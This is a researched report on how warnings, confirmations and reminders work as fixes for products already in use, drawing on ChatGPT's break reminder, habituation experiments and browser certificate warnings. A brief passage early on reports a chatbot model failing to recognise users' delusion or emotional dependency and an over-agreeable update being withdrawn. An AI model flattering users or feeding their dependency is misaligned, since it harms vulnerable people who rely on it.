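# Warnings, confirmations and reminders as the fix for AI products already in use

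## What warnings, confirmations and reminders are, and why they come last

Warnings, confirmations and reminders are messages that a maker adds to a product so that people will use it more safely. They are usually the cheapest change to make to a product already in use, and in software they can reach every user within days. Makers of AI products add them when people misuse a product or trust it too much, while leaving the rest of the product largely unchanged. A remedy is the change a manufacturer makes to correct a defect in products already sold, and a regulator may have to decide whether a message is an adequate one. That depends on whether the message changes what people do, and for how long.

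OpenAI added one such message to its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 4 August 2025. During long sessions, a pop-up began to ask users whether this was a good time for a break, with "Keep chatting" on one of its two buttons. In the announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted that its 4o model had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that safety researchers at OpenAI had already suggested a nudge to take a break. They had worked with a team at M.I.T. on a month-long study of 981 people, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, when hundreds of millions of people were using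 ChatGPT and reports had arrived of how badly some of them had fared.

The pop-up doesn't change the chatbot's answers, and it helps only if the person who sees it closes the chat. The same is true of some of the measures below.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message that informs the user of a hazard and leaves the choice to the user | The line about hot-oil burns in a turkey fryer's manual |
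| Confirmation (permission prompt) | A step that stops an action until the user approves it | The box that asks whether to empty a computer's trash folder for good |
| Reminder (nag) | A message that returns on a schedule, or whenever a sensor infers that the user has stopped paying attention | A watch that buzzes every hour to get its wearer to stand up |
| Escalation | A sequence in which an ignored reminder grows more intrusive | A seat-belt light that gives way to a chime, then to a louder chime |
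| Lockout | Loss of access to a feature for a time after the user has ignored reminders | A bank's app that suspends transfers after a customer ignores repeated requests to renew an identity document |
| Hard stop | A block that the user cannot dismiss, or can dismiss only with outside approval | A self-checkout till that will not sell wine until an employee has checked the buyer's age |

### Design, guard, warn

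Safety engineers treat a message to the user as the last thing to try. Their usual formula is "design, guard, warn." *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) gives examples. A hair spray maker can design out a hazard by replacing a flammable propellant with a nonflammable one. A punch press maker can guard against a hazard by requiring the operator to press two switches at once, one with each hand, so that no finger is under the piston when it comes down. If neither is feasible, the maker warns. Warnings rank third because they are less reliable. People may miss them, misunderstand them, or understand them and carry on anyway.

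The nonflammable propellant protects everyone who picks up the can without any effort on their part, while a warning protects only people who act on it, and they have to do so every time. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide to workplace hazards from the US public health agency, ranks measures on a similar basis. Its upper levels work without significant human interaction, while the work rules and protective equipment at the bottom require continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

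The US military's standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), has a finer scale. Engineers should first eliminate the hazard by design, then change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add features that interrupt an accident as it unfolds. Next come devices that detect a dangerous condition and alert people to it, and last come signs, procedures, training and protective gear. By that logic, an attention reminder in a car, which depends on a sensor, ranks above a permanent line of small print under a chatbot. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, the standard advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and gear. Engineers also may not record a hazard as eliminated because of a warning, however good the warning is.

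Confirmations don't fit neatly into this scheme. A confirmation stops the action, as a guard does, but the person whose judgement is in doubt can dismiss it. Laughery and Wogalter class a doctor's prescription as a guard, but in that case someone other than the patient gives the approval. On that reading, a hard stop is a guard, while a confirmation that the user can click away is closer to a warning that also pauses the action.

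Warnings still have a place. Laughery and Wogalter point out that a fence around a power station should still carry a sign. They object to using a warning in place of an easy redesign. Their example is a turkey fryer that stands on three legs and can tip over, spilling hot oil. The manual advises owners to keep children and pets away, but a fourth leg or a ring around the base would do more, at modest cost, if any.

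### When a redesign is unavailable, and when it is unwelcome

The better options, elimination and substitution, get harder to apply once a product is in use. According to the CDC guide, they may be the simplest and cheapest measures at the design stage but among the most difficult to bring into an existing process. For AI products, the obstacle may be any of the following.

- **Installed hardware.** A car that left the factory without a camera facing the driver cannot track the driver's eyes, whatever software the maker sends it later.
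- **Released weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that has published them cannot call the copies back. It also has little hold over what other people's versions display, so even a warning may not reach the user.
- **No known fix.** Ideally a chatbot would flag its doubtful answers and leave the rest alone. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, judged language models unable to express uncertainty reliably, though they saw promise in newer ways of estimating it. Without such a tool, the maker can only attach the same caution to everything.
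- **The risky ability is the product.** A coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on its own, can delete files because it can run commands, and customers pay for it to run commands.
- **Cost and delay.** Retraining a model or recalling a car takes time, during which people go on using it. A message can cover the interval.

A redesign may also create a new hazard. Laughery and Wogalter note that when the United States and other countries banned chlorofluorocarbons from hair spray to protect the ozone layer, the spray became more hazardous to its users.

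Hardware, published weights and a missing technique can make a redesign impossible. Customer demand and cost more often make it unwelcome, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. The two are easily confused, as with reclining front seats in cars. In a reclined seat the shoulder belt no longer touches the torso and loses its effect, so nearly all manufacturers warn in the owner's manual against reclining while the car is moving. Studies that Laughery and Wogalter cite found most people unaware of the danger. Yet a seat that stops at a safe angle appears to be technically and economically feasible. According to Laughery and Wogalter, manufacturers passed it over because they believed customers want the reclining feature and because a tired driver can pull over and rest. A guard such as an interlock could keep the car from driving off with the seat down and still let a parked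 driver sleep, which would leave customer demand as the only remaining reason.

ChatGPT also falls on the "could redesign" side. OpenAI had already withdrawn an over-agreeable update earlier in 2025. Later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* described changes to the default model and the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models, alongside the break reminders. A company that runs the model itself can change the model, so for such a company "we added a reminder" cannot rest on the plea that nothing else was possible. (Product liability law and safety regulation have their own versions of this test.)

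### From the message to the behaviour

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, to describe what has to happen between a warning and safe behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) sets out a recent version. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, whose attention has to switch to the message and stay there. Comprehension and memory come next, then beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and finally, possibly, behaviour. A block at any stage can end the process. The losses also compound. If 90% of people get through each of five stages, only 59% reach the end.

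Failure looks different at each step. A user who never noticed the warning will say afterwards that there was none. Placement strongly affects whether people notice a warning. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with.

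A user who noticed a warning but did not understand it drew the wrong conclusion from the words, or none. Vague wording makes this more likely. For example, "you could be injured" conveys much less than "severe lung injury can result". The American standard requires that 85% of the general population understand a safety symbol, but the international standard requires only 67%, so a symbol can meet the international standard even if a third of people do not understand it.

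A user who understands a warning may still disbelieve it, thinking it is meant for somebody else. People tend to see less danger in a familiar product, whereas those who had been hurt by a product, or knew someone who had, reported a stronger intention to take precautions.

Motivation fails when the user believes the warning but thinks complying means giving up too much. *Why Warnings Fail* (2004), from the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, says that complying will probably keep the user from easily reaching some goal, so the user weighs that loss. Following the break reminder, for example, means leaving a conversation the user is enjoying. Some people who want to comply still fail to act, because the message came too late or didn't say what to do, as when a sign recommends "protective equipment" without naming any.

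Evidence about the early steps is much easier to get than evidence about the last one, compliance. Wogalter and colleagues observed in 2002 that very few warnings in use had been tested to see whether they work. Measuring compliance is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so researchers often ask people what they noticed, what they remember or what they intend to do. Compliance outside the laboratory also usually means extra effort or a worse result, as the human-factors website Visual Expert points out, and laboratory subjects don't face these drawbacks. A maker's survey in which nine out of ten users understood a new notice is therefore evidence that people understand it, but only weak evidence that they will comply with it.

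### Three reasons people ignore a warning

An ignored warning can have quite different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Habituation means responding less to a stimulus because it has been repeated. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain the mechanism through dual-process theory. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. Each time the person sees a warning after that, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares it with the model, and responds less if the two match. In C-HIP terms, this is a failure of attention. It can happen even when every warning is true. Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation because the new version no longer matches the model (the next section gives the measurements).

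Learned distrust comes from false alarms, which are warnings shown when no harm would have followed. The user still sees the message but no longer believes it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When a detector is usually wrong, reducing false alarms might restore the user's trust, but changing the warning's colours will not.

The third cause is that the user accepts the risk. They notice, understand and believe the warning, but go ahead because the benefit seems worth it. The warning may still have served its purpose, since warnings are partly meant to let people make an informed choice. That argument is weaker when other people bear the harm, or when the user is a child or in distress. If the authorities want someone who has accepted the risk to act differently, a better message is unlikely to work. They have to make compliance easier or add a guard.

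### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings

Learned distrust is hard to avoid because dangerous events are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 actions, it would produce the following results.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
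| Safe actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The share of warnings that are true, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Here that is 99 / (99 + 999), or about 9%. Ten out of eleven warnings are false, even though most people would call the detector 99% accurate. Catching the one missed action would barely change the figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of true warnings to about half, and so would a tenfold rise in the share of dangerous actions, to 1 in 100. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms from even a sensitive system will precede one.

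*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants could not check an alarm and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. Earlier research had found that some people answer every alarm or none, while others match probabilities, answering roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. A probability matcher in the worked example would heed about 9% of warnings, true and false alike, and so would stop about 9 of the 99 dangerous actions the detector had caught.

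Ignoring such warnings can even be sensible. If 9% of them are correct, heeding one is worthwhile only if the harm it might prevent is more than about eleven times as bad as the interruption. But Manzey and colleagues also found that the cry-wolf effect shrank dramatically when participants could check an alarm against other information, regardless of how much effort the check took. Workload from other tasks did affect the result, so a busy user may not stop to inspect each prompt.

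### What to count

Adherence is the share of warnings after which the user does what the warning advises. The override rate, or click-through rate, is 100% minus adherence. Both are easy to log but can easily be misread. The probability matcher above has an override rate of 91%, the same as an ideal user who heeds all 99 true warnings and overrides all 999 false ones. An investigator has to know which warnings were true to tell the two users apart.

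With AI systems, the hazard is often the answer itself. People overrely on a system when they follow its output, or trust its operation, even though it is wrong or unfit for the task. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, distinct from the trust people feel. A programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole has overrelied on the system, regardless of how much they say they trust AI. Evidence that a disclaimer lowers reported trust therefore doesn't show that it lowers overreliance.

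*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal, appropriate reliance, as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. A warning that makes people doubt everything would reduce overreliance but also lead them to reject good answers, so a fair test has to include both correct and incorrect answers. Overall accuracy will not reveal overreliance, because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well on average despite accepting all of its mistakes.

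## How the response to a repeated warning fades

Before 2018, researchers had mostly studied habituation to security warnings within a single laboratory session, and many only inferred it from people ignoring a message. Vance and colleagues at Brigham Young University ran two longer experiments, one following people's attention over a working week and the other following their behaviour over three weeks. Both compared static warnings, which always look the same, with polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown.

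### Five days in a scanner

For the first experiment, the team recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and excluded one after the scanner malfunctioned. Each of the other 15 lay in an MRI scanner at the same time every day for five days. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which track neural activity, while an eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds apiece and rated how severe the content was. Of these, 160 were security warnings. Twenty static warnings appeared four times each. Twenty polymorphic warnings also appeared four times each but looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) had tested twelve such variations on 25 people, and these four held attention best. The remaining 100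 images were ordinary software screens, 20 of them new each day. The new images served as a baseline for distinguishing habituation from fatigue, because a tired participant would respond less to them too.

Activity in the brain's visual-processing areas fell as a warning was repeated within a session. The number of eye fixations on the warning also fell, by about 0.25 per showing, or roughly 0.76 between the first and fourth showings of the day. The first showing the next day had on average 0.37 more fixations than the last showing of the day before, so people recovered about half of the day's decline overnight, and the rest accumulated from day to day. The average number of fixations per warning was 9.1 on the first day and 8.1, 8.1, 7.7 and 7.4 on the next four, a drop of 19% overall. More than half of that drop had happened by the second day.

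It is less clear whether recovery itself weakens over time. The scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days and none on the fifth, but a formal test detected a downward trend only in the eye-tracking data.

Changing a warning's appearance seems to slow the loss of attention within a session. Eye fixations fell by about 0.2 per showing for these polymorphic warnings, against 0.31 for static ones. The changes had no detectable effect on how much attention recovered overnight.

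### Why habituation is not carelessness

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that visual processing fell dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, and fell further after that. Such an early drop counts against blaming the users, because someone who has seen a warning once has hardly had time to get bored with it or to learn that it is usually false.

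The people in the five-day experiment also followed instructions, rating 99.8% of the images, and they rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary software screens. Even so, their visual attention to the warnings fell with repetition.

Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is a learned sequence of actions that a cue sets off, such as clicking "OK" whenever a box appears. Habituation comes earlier, at the attention stage of C-HIP, and requires no action. Biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa, and it saves energy for stimuli that matter. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues concluded in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, an earlier report on the scanner experiment, that training people to try harder to pay attention will not be enough on its own. They advised software makers to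 drop routine alerts and save polymorphic designs for important ones.

The scans alone don't show that people stop heeding repeated warnings, though. Neuroscientists still disagree about why the brain responds less to a repeated image. The neurons involved may tire, the brain may come to expect the image, or both. Even if attention drops automatically, the click that follows may be deliberate. People who recognise a warning at a glance may still do what it advises, and a participant who fixates on it seven times in three seconds is still looking at it.

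### Three weeks of app permissions

The second experiment measured behavior by having students install apps on their own Android phones, from an app store that the team had built but passed off as somebody else's. Every weekday for three weeks, they chose three of ten apps in a new category, installed them and ranked them. Tapping "Download" brought up a warning that listed the permissions the app wanted.

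The instructions told participants not to download any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, or selling web-browsing data. A quiz checked that participants knew the list, and the instructions said they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for these permissions. Adherence meant refusing such an app.

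The analysis covers the 102 students who completed at least seven days, out of 134 who started. Of these, 55 saw static warnings and 47 saw polymorphic ones. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, which is far closer to ordinary phone use than 160 a day in a scanner. The polymorphic warning had 16 versions, half of them animated, and the store rotated four at a time.

| Warning | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks | Override rate after three weeks |
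|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 87% | 55% | 45% |
| Polymorphic | 87% | 76% | 24% |
| Both groups together | 87% | 64% | 36% |

In the team's statistical model, each static warning a person had already seen cut the odds of refusing a risky app by only about 2.7%, and each polymorphic warning by about 1.2%. But the average participant saw around 71 warnings. If the odds of refusing start at 8 to 1 and fall by 2.7% with each of 71 warnings, they end up slightly better than even, which is close to the 55% refusal rate the team observed. A break of a day or more helped here as well, roughly doubling the odds of refusing, though this estimate only just reached statistical significance.

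Apart from habituation, adherence may have fallen because participants learned that the warnings were often false alarms. No risky app ever did any harm, and nearly two-thirds of all the warnings listed only harmless permissions. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the polymorphic one. So false alarms can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, but they could explain the 11-point drop in the polymorphic group.

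In the survey at the end, participants rated how concerned they had been about the forbidden permissions at an average of 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the harmless ones. They apparently still believed the forbidden permissions were dangerous, so it seems more likely that they had stopped paying attention or knowingly gone ahead than that they had stopped believing the warnings. These ratings are weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the researchers had taught participants which permissions to worry about.

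### When ordinary notifications wear out a warning nobody has seen

Phones and computers show many more routine notifications than warnings, often in boxes of the same design. If habituation to the notifications carries over to warnings, an effect researchers call generalisation, people could pay little attention to a warning even the first time they see it.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested the idea online in 2019 with 600 people. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, believing the pictures came from live and possibly unsafe websites. After each picture, a box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. The task ended when a Firefox-style message appeared instead of the score box. Half the participants saw this message after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The rest saw it after the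 fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14. The click-through rates below are calculated from the odds the team reported.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through when it came first | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Website asks for the user's location | Closest | about 25% | about 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser extension | Close | about 25% | about 39% |
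| Browser offers to open a spreadsheet with macros | Low | about 13% | about 8% |
| Browser offers to save a program | Low | about 3% | about 3% |

Only the two look-alikes became easier to click through, and people also responded to them faster. To check for fatigue, the team showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. These participants responded no faster after 14 score boxes than at the start, so fatigue doesn't explain the result.

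Resemblance is a less certain explanation than the table suggests. The four messages differed in content as well as appearance. One offered to save a program, which makes little sense in the middle of a picture-sorting task and may have made people suspicious. So few people clicked through that message that the data are compatible with anything from a large fall to a sevenfold rise in the odds. The result for the extension request was also borderline. A cleaner test would show the same warning in two different designs.

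Later work by the same team supports the basic finding. In *The Fog of Warnings*, a longer article under the same main title, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment. They found carry-over, and a warning resisted it better if it looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different action. As an example of a different action, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, describe a slider that the user has to drag, whereas ordinary boxes need only a click. The 2025 article adds that carry-over may affect even people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification.

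The attention users give a warning therefore depends partly on messages that have nothing to do with safety. If a new warning appears in the product's standard message box, users are already partly habituated to it the first time they see it.

### How far the findings reach

Most of these results come from one team, but others have found similar effects in short experiments. In *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft varied how often a box appeared before its text changed. Showing it more often cut the share of people who noticed the change at once to a third. A 2007 laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón found that people ignored a warning less often in risky situations if its buttons kept changing places, a simple form of polymorphism.

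In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched 13 research venues for replications published between 2016 and 2025. They found 24, none of which kept both the original setting and method. Only one concerned habituation to warnings, and it revisited an experiment from six years earlier rather than the three-week study.

That one replication, *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019), put money at stake on the grounds that participants in earlier studies had lost almost nothing by ignoring a message. The same criticism applies to the app-store experiment, where participants risked only course credit. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to judge. Real losses might have kept people alert for longer, but ordinary users don't take a quiz on which permissions to refuse, so the 87% at the start is probably higher than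 a real product would get.

Three weeks is also short compared with the years that people spend using a car or a chatbot. The experiment doesn't show whether adherence in the static group would have kept falling at the same rate, which would have taken it to 23% after another three weeks. In the scanner, the response fell most steeply at first, and in the Batman task, people's response times to the score box levelled off after about four showings. Adherence might level off too, and makers with data on real users are better placed to find out where. The browser companies have looked. The long-term effect of polymorphic warnings is also uncertain, since users would become familiar with the store's 16 versions over a year.

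Then there is the matter of what to compare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a 2026 paper on methods, splits the effect of a decision aid at a given moment into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

Here τ is the effect on people who have been using the aid from the start, δ is the effect it would have on people first using it at that moment, and Δ is the difference that earlier exposure makes. Measuring Δ requires a group of newcomers. The app-store experiment had none on its last day, so some of the decline may reflect boredom with the assignment. According to the paper, Δ could also be positive, because people may learn with practice when an aid is right and follow it more selectively. A falling response to warnings is therefore a problem only if people stop heeding the true ones, as they did in the app-store experiment.

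A new design also does not help users who knowingly accept the risk. The experiment could not distinguish them from inattentive users, and some of the 24% who overrode polymorphic warnings at the end may well have understood the risk and accepted it.

Early evidence from an AI product suggests a similar gap between noticing and acting. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each reply, a language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot, checked the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and claims that were probably made up. A small label under the reply showed whether the model had found any, and clicking the label opened an explanation. Nearly all the users reported becoming more aware of the risks, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to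 a discernible change in behaviour.

The designers kept the label small and did not require users to respond to it, partly to avoid tiring them. But it appears under every reply, including replies with no problems. A heavy user could see more of these labels in a day than the students saw permission warnings in three weeks.

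## Browser certificate warnings

Browser makers can count what millions of people do when a warning interrupts real browsing. Most of their published work concerns the certificate warning, a full page that appears in place of a website when the browser cannot confirm which server it has reached. A site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, presents a certificate in which a recognised authority vouches for the site's identity. The browser checks that it recognises the authority, that the name on the certificate matches the site's and that the certificate is in date. If a check fails, somebody on the network, such as whoever runs a café's wifi, may be intercepting the connection and posing as the site to read or alter the user's data.

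Most warnings, though, are false alarms, because real interceptions are much rarer than ordinary faults. The site's owner may have let the certificate expire, a hotel's login page may have interrupted the connection, or the clock on the user's computer may be wrong. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, estimated that faults like these set off hundreds of millions of warnings a month. The browser often cannot tell such a fault from an attack.

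### From the laboratory to 25 million warnings

The early evidence was discouraging. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On a bank's site, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 overrode the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, whose warning was harder to override. The rates were slightly higher on a library's site.

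When another team repeated the study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. A 2007 experiment had found a similar problem. Just over half of its 57 participants overrode a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied browser warnings outside the laboratory. They counted 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013, among people who had agreed to share usage statistics.

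| Warning | Override rate in Firefox | Override rate in Chrome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site imitates another to collect passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of five of the six types. The exception was Chrome's certificate warning. (Firefox's certificate figure is the least secure, since it comes from about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions.)

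The kind of hazard explains part of the variation in override rates. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list of dangerous sites that was very rarely wrong, whereas certificate warnings were often false. People overrode the malware and phishing warnings less often. But the kind of hazard can't explain why Chrome's users overrode certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's users did, a gap of 37 percentage points.

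Akhawe and Felt doubted that the number of clicks was responsible, even though Firefox required three and Chrome one. For malware and phishing warnings it was Chrome that required the extra click, and Chrome still had the higher override rates. They took two other differences more seriously:

- **Hard stops.** Chrome allowed no override on certain sites with important private data, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These cases made up 20% of its certificate warnings, against 1% in Firefox, and the override rates leave them out. If people would have heeded nearly all of them, that accounts for up to 15 points of the gap.
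- **Remembered decisions.** Firefox by default stored a user's decision to proceed, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record one override out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine out of ten, or 90%, for exactly the same behaviour.

An override rate depends partly on what the product counts. A regulator comparing the rates of two products, or of one product before and after a change, would need to know whether each product or version saves users' earlier decisions.

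The data also suggest that people were thinking. Chrome users overrode 82% of warnings about an unrecognised authority but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox's final dialog, people unticked the box for storing the exception permanently about a fifth of the time. But nearly half of the overrides in Chrome came within 1.5 seconds, and people clicked through the most common error fastest. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue. It could equally be learned distrust of the warning, because regular visitors to a site with an unrecognised authority see the same warning every time and have seen no harm come of it.

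People disbelieve even a reliable warning if they trust the site more. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, analysed 3.9 million malware warnings that Chrome showed in early 2014. People overrode 25.4% of the warnings on sites they had visited before and 13.1% of those on new sites. Survey participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to carry malware, so the warning was probably a mistake, but attackers do compromise reputable sites. When a hacked advertising network triggered warnings on YouTube and ABC News in February 2013, a few news outlets told readers to heed them, and the daily override rate fell from 15% to 8%. This is only one episode, but it fits the laboratory finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them against another source.

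### Redesigning the warning

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues put a copy of Firefox's certificate warning into Chrome to find out how much of the gap came from design. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) Over ten days in August 2013, they showed randomly chosen users either the standard warning or one of six alternatives, for a total of 130,754 warnings.

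Users overrode Chrome's standard warning 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time. Other design differences had little effect. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to the Chrome warning changed the rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Removing the human figure from the Firefox copy or restyling the copy in Google's colours made no difference. The copy required two clicks to get through, but 98% of users who made the first also made the second.

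Firefox's real warning also had a pop-up with technical details, and about 15% of people turned back there. After allowing for that, Felt and colleagues attributed 12 to 20 of the 37 points to design. They suspected the text, the layout or the default button because they had ruled out other design features.

The next redesign separated the warning's text from the rest of the warning. In the 2015 paper *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted users to understand the warning well enough to make an informed decision or, failing that, at least to turn back. The old text was about certificates and operating systems. The new text had the headline "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Its reading level dropped from eleventh grade to roughly sixth grade on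 a standard readability formula.

For the fallback goal, the team used what they called opinionated design, which uses visual cues to promote a recommended action. The old warning gave its two choices equal prominence. The new one had a bright blue button for going back and a grey text link for proceeding, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced", so users could see which option Google recommended without reading the warning.

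The team tested four combinations on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014, with 4,000 to 4,700 warnings in each group.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---:|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | Opinionated, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | Opinionated, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, and the opinionated design raised it by another 26. Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 in August 2014. Adherence in the field was 37% in the last month of the old warning and 62% in the first weeks of the new one. Each figure covers more than 20 million warnings.

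Novelty might explain some of the gain, as with polymorphic warnings, but adherence was still 61% the following winter. Most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had much less opportunity to habituate than the students in the app-store experiment. The 61% is an average over all warnings, so adherence could still have fallen among the few people who see many.

### Behaviour changed more than understanding

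The same team used one-question online surveys to measure how well people understood the warnings, and collected 7,537 responses. Each respondent saw a mock warning with text from one of five browser versions, all in the same plain layout.

One question asked whether someone who ignored the error while checking email might get malware on their computer or might have their email read by a hacker. The second answer is correct. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% of respondents chose it, and with the new text 49.2% did, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

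Another question asked what information a hacker might see if the user ignored the error on a given site. For Facebook, only 12% of people who saw the new text gave the intended answer, the photos friends had posted, while 75% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. For Bank of America, 18% picked bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Whichever text they saw, people rated an attack as more likely to succeed during online banking than while watching films, which is sensible because a bank's site is less likely to be misconfigured.

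The wording improved understanding a little but barely changed behaviour, while the layout changed behaviour without explaining anything. In terms of the C-HIP model, opinionated design gets people to the last step, behaviour, without most of them understanding the warning. Felt and colleagues considered understanding the more important goal and said they had failed to achieve it.

The 62% figure does not show how many people the warning protected. The team could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they did not know whether people turned back more often when the attack was real. A person who follows the blue button without understanding the threat will leave a harmless site as readily as an intercepted one, and most of the extra people who turned back were probably leaving harmless sites. Others may have missed the "Advanced" link or opened the page in another browser. The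 team found no complaints in Chrome's help centre about a missing link, but had no way to count people who switched browsers.

Steering people this way is easiest to defend when the recommended choice is at most a minor inconvenience and nearly always safe, as leaving a web page usually is.

### Removing the false alarms

Improving a warning's appearance does not stop it from being shown when there is no attack, so Acer and colleagues studied what caused the errors. Chrome users who had volunteered to share their errors sent 361 million reports between April 2016 and March 2017. The team checked whether Google's web crawler had met the same error on the same site. If it had, they attributed the error to the site; otherwise, the user's device or network could be the cause.

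Researchers could classify nearly two-thirds of the certificate error reports. About half of these errors came from faulty sites and half from faulty devices or networks, whereas earlier research had looked only at sites. On Windows, wrong clocks caused a third of all the reports. Government agencies ran 65 of the 100 sites that generated the most errors, so people were learning to click through warnings to reach pages such as tax portals.

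The team built four repairs.

| Cause of the false warning | What Chrome does instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The site sends an incomplete set of certificates, which Android did not complete | Fetches the missing ones itself | Share of Android certificate warnings with this cause fell from 36% to 3% |
| The device's clock is wrong | Checks the time with a Google server and asks the user to correct the clock | Chrome recognises 96% of such cases, up from 68% |
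| A hotel or airport login page intercepts the connection | Recognises known login pages from a list and asks the user to log in | The list matched 3.8% of name errors in a trial |
| The certificate covers the address with "www" but not without it, or the reverse | Redirects to the address that works | Resolved 1.8% of name errors |

Fetching a missing certificate is a true redesign, since the page loads and the user never learns that anything was wrong. The clock message still depends on the user, but it explains the problem and how to fix it. In 53% of the reports where Chrome showed this message, the user changed the clock before leaving the page, compared with 3.9% when a clock error produced the ordinary certificate warning. Clear instructions probably account for only part of that difference. Users couldn't click past the clock message, so they had to correct the clock to reach the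 site in Chrome. The comparison was also not randomised, and at that time Chrome recognised only the most inaccurate clocks.

Acer and colleagues expected the four repairs together to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. That would spare people many interruptions, but it would do less to make the warning credible. If 1 warning in 100 was true before, removing 25 false ones would raise that to 1 in 75.

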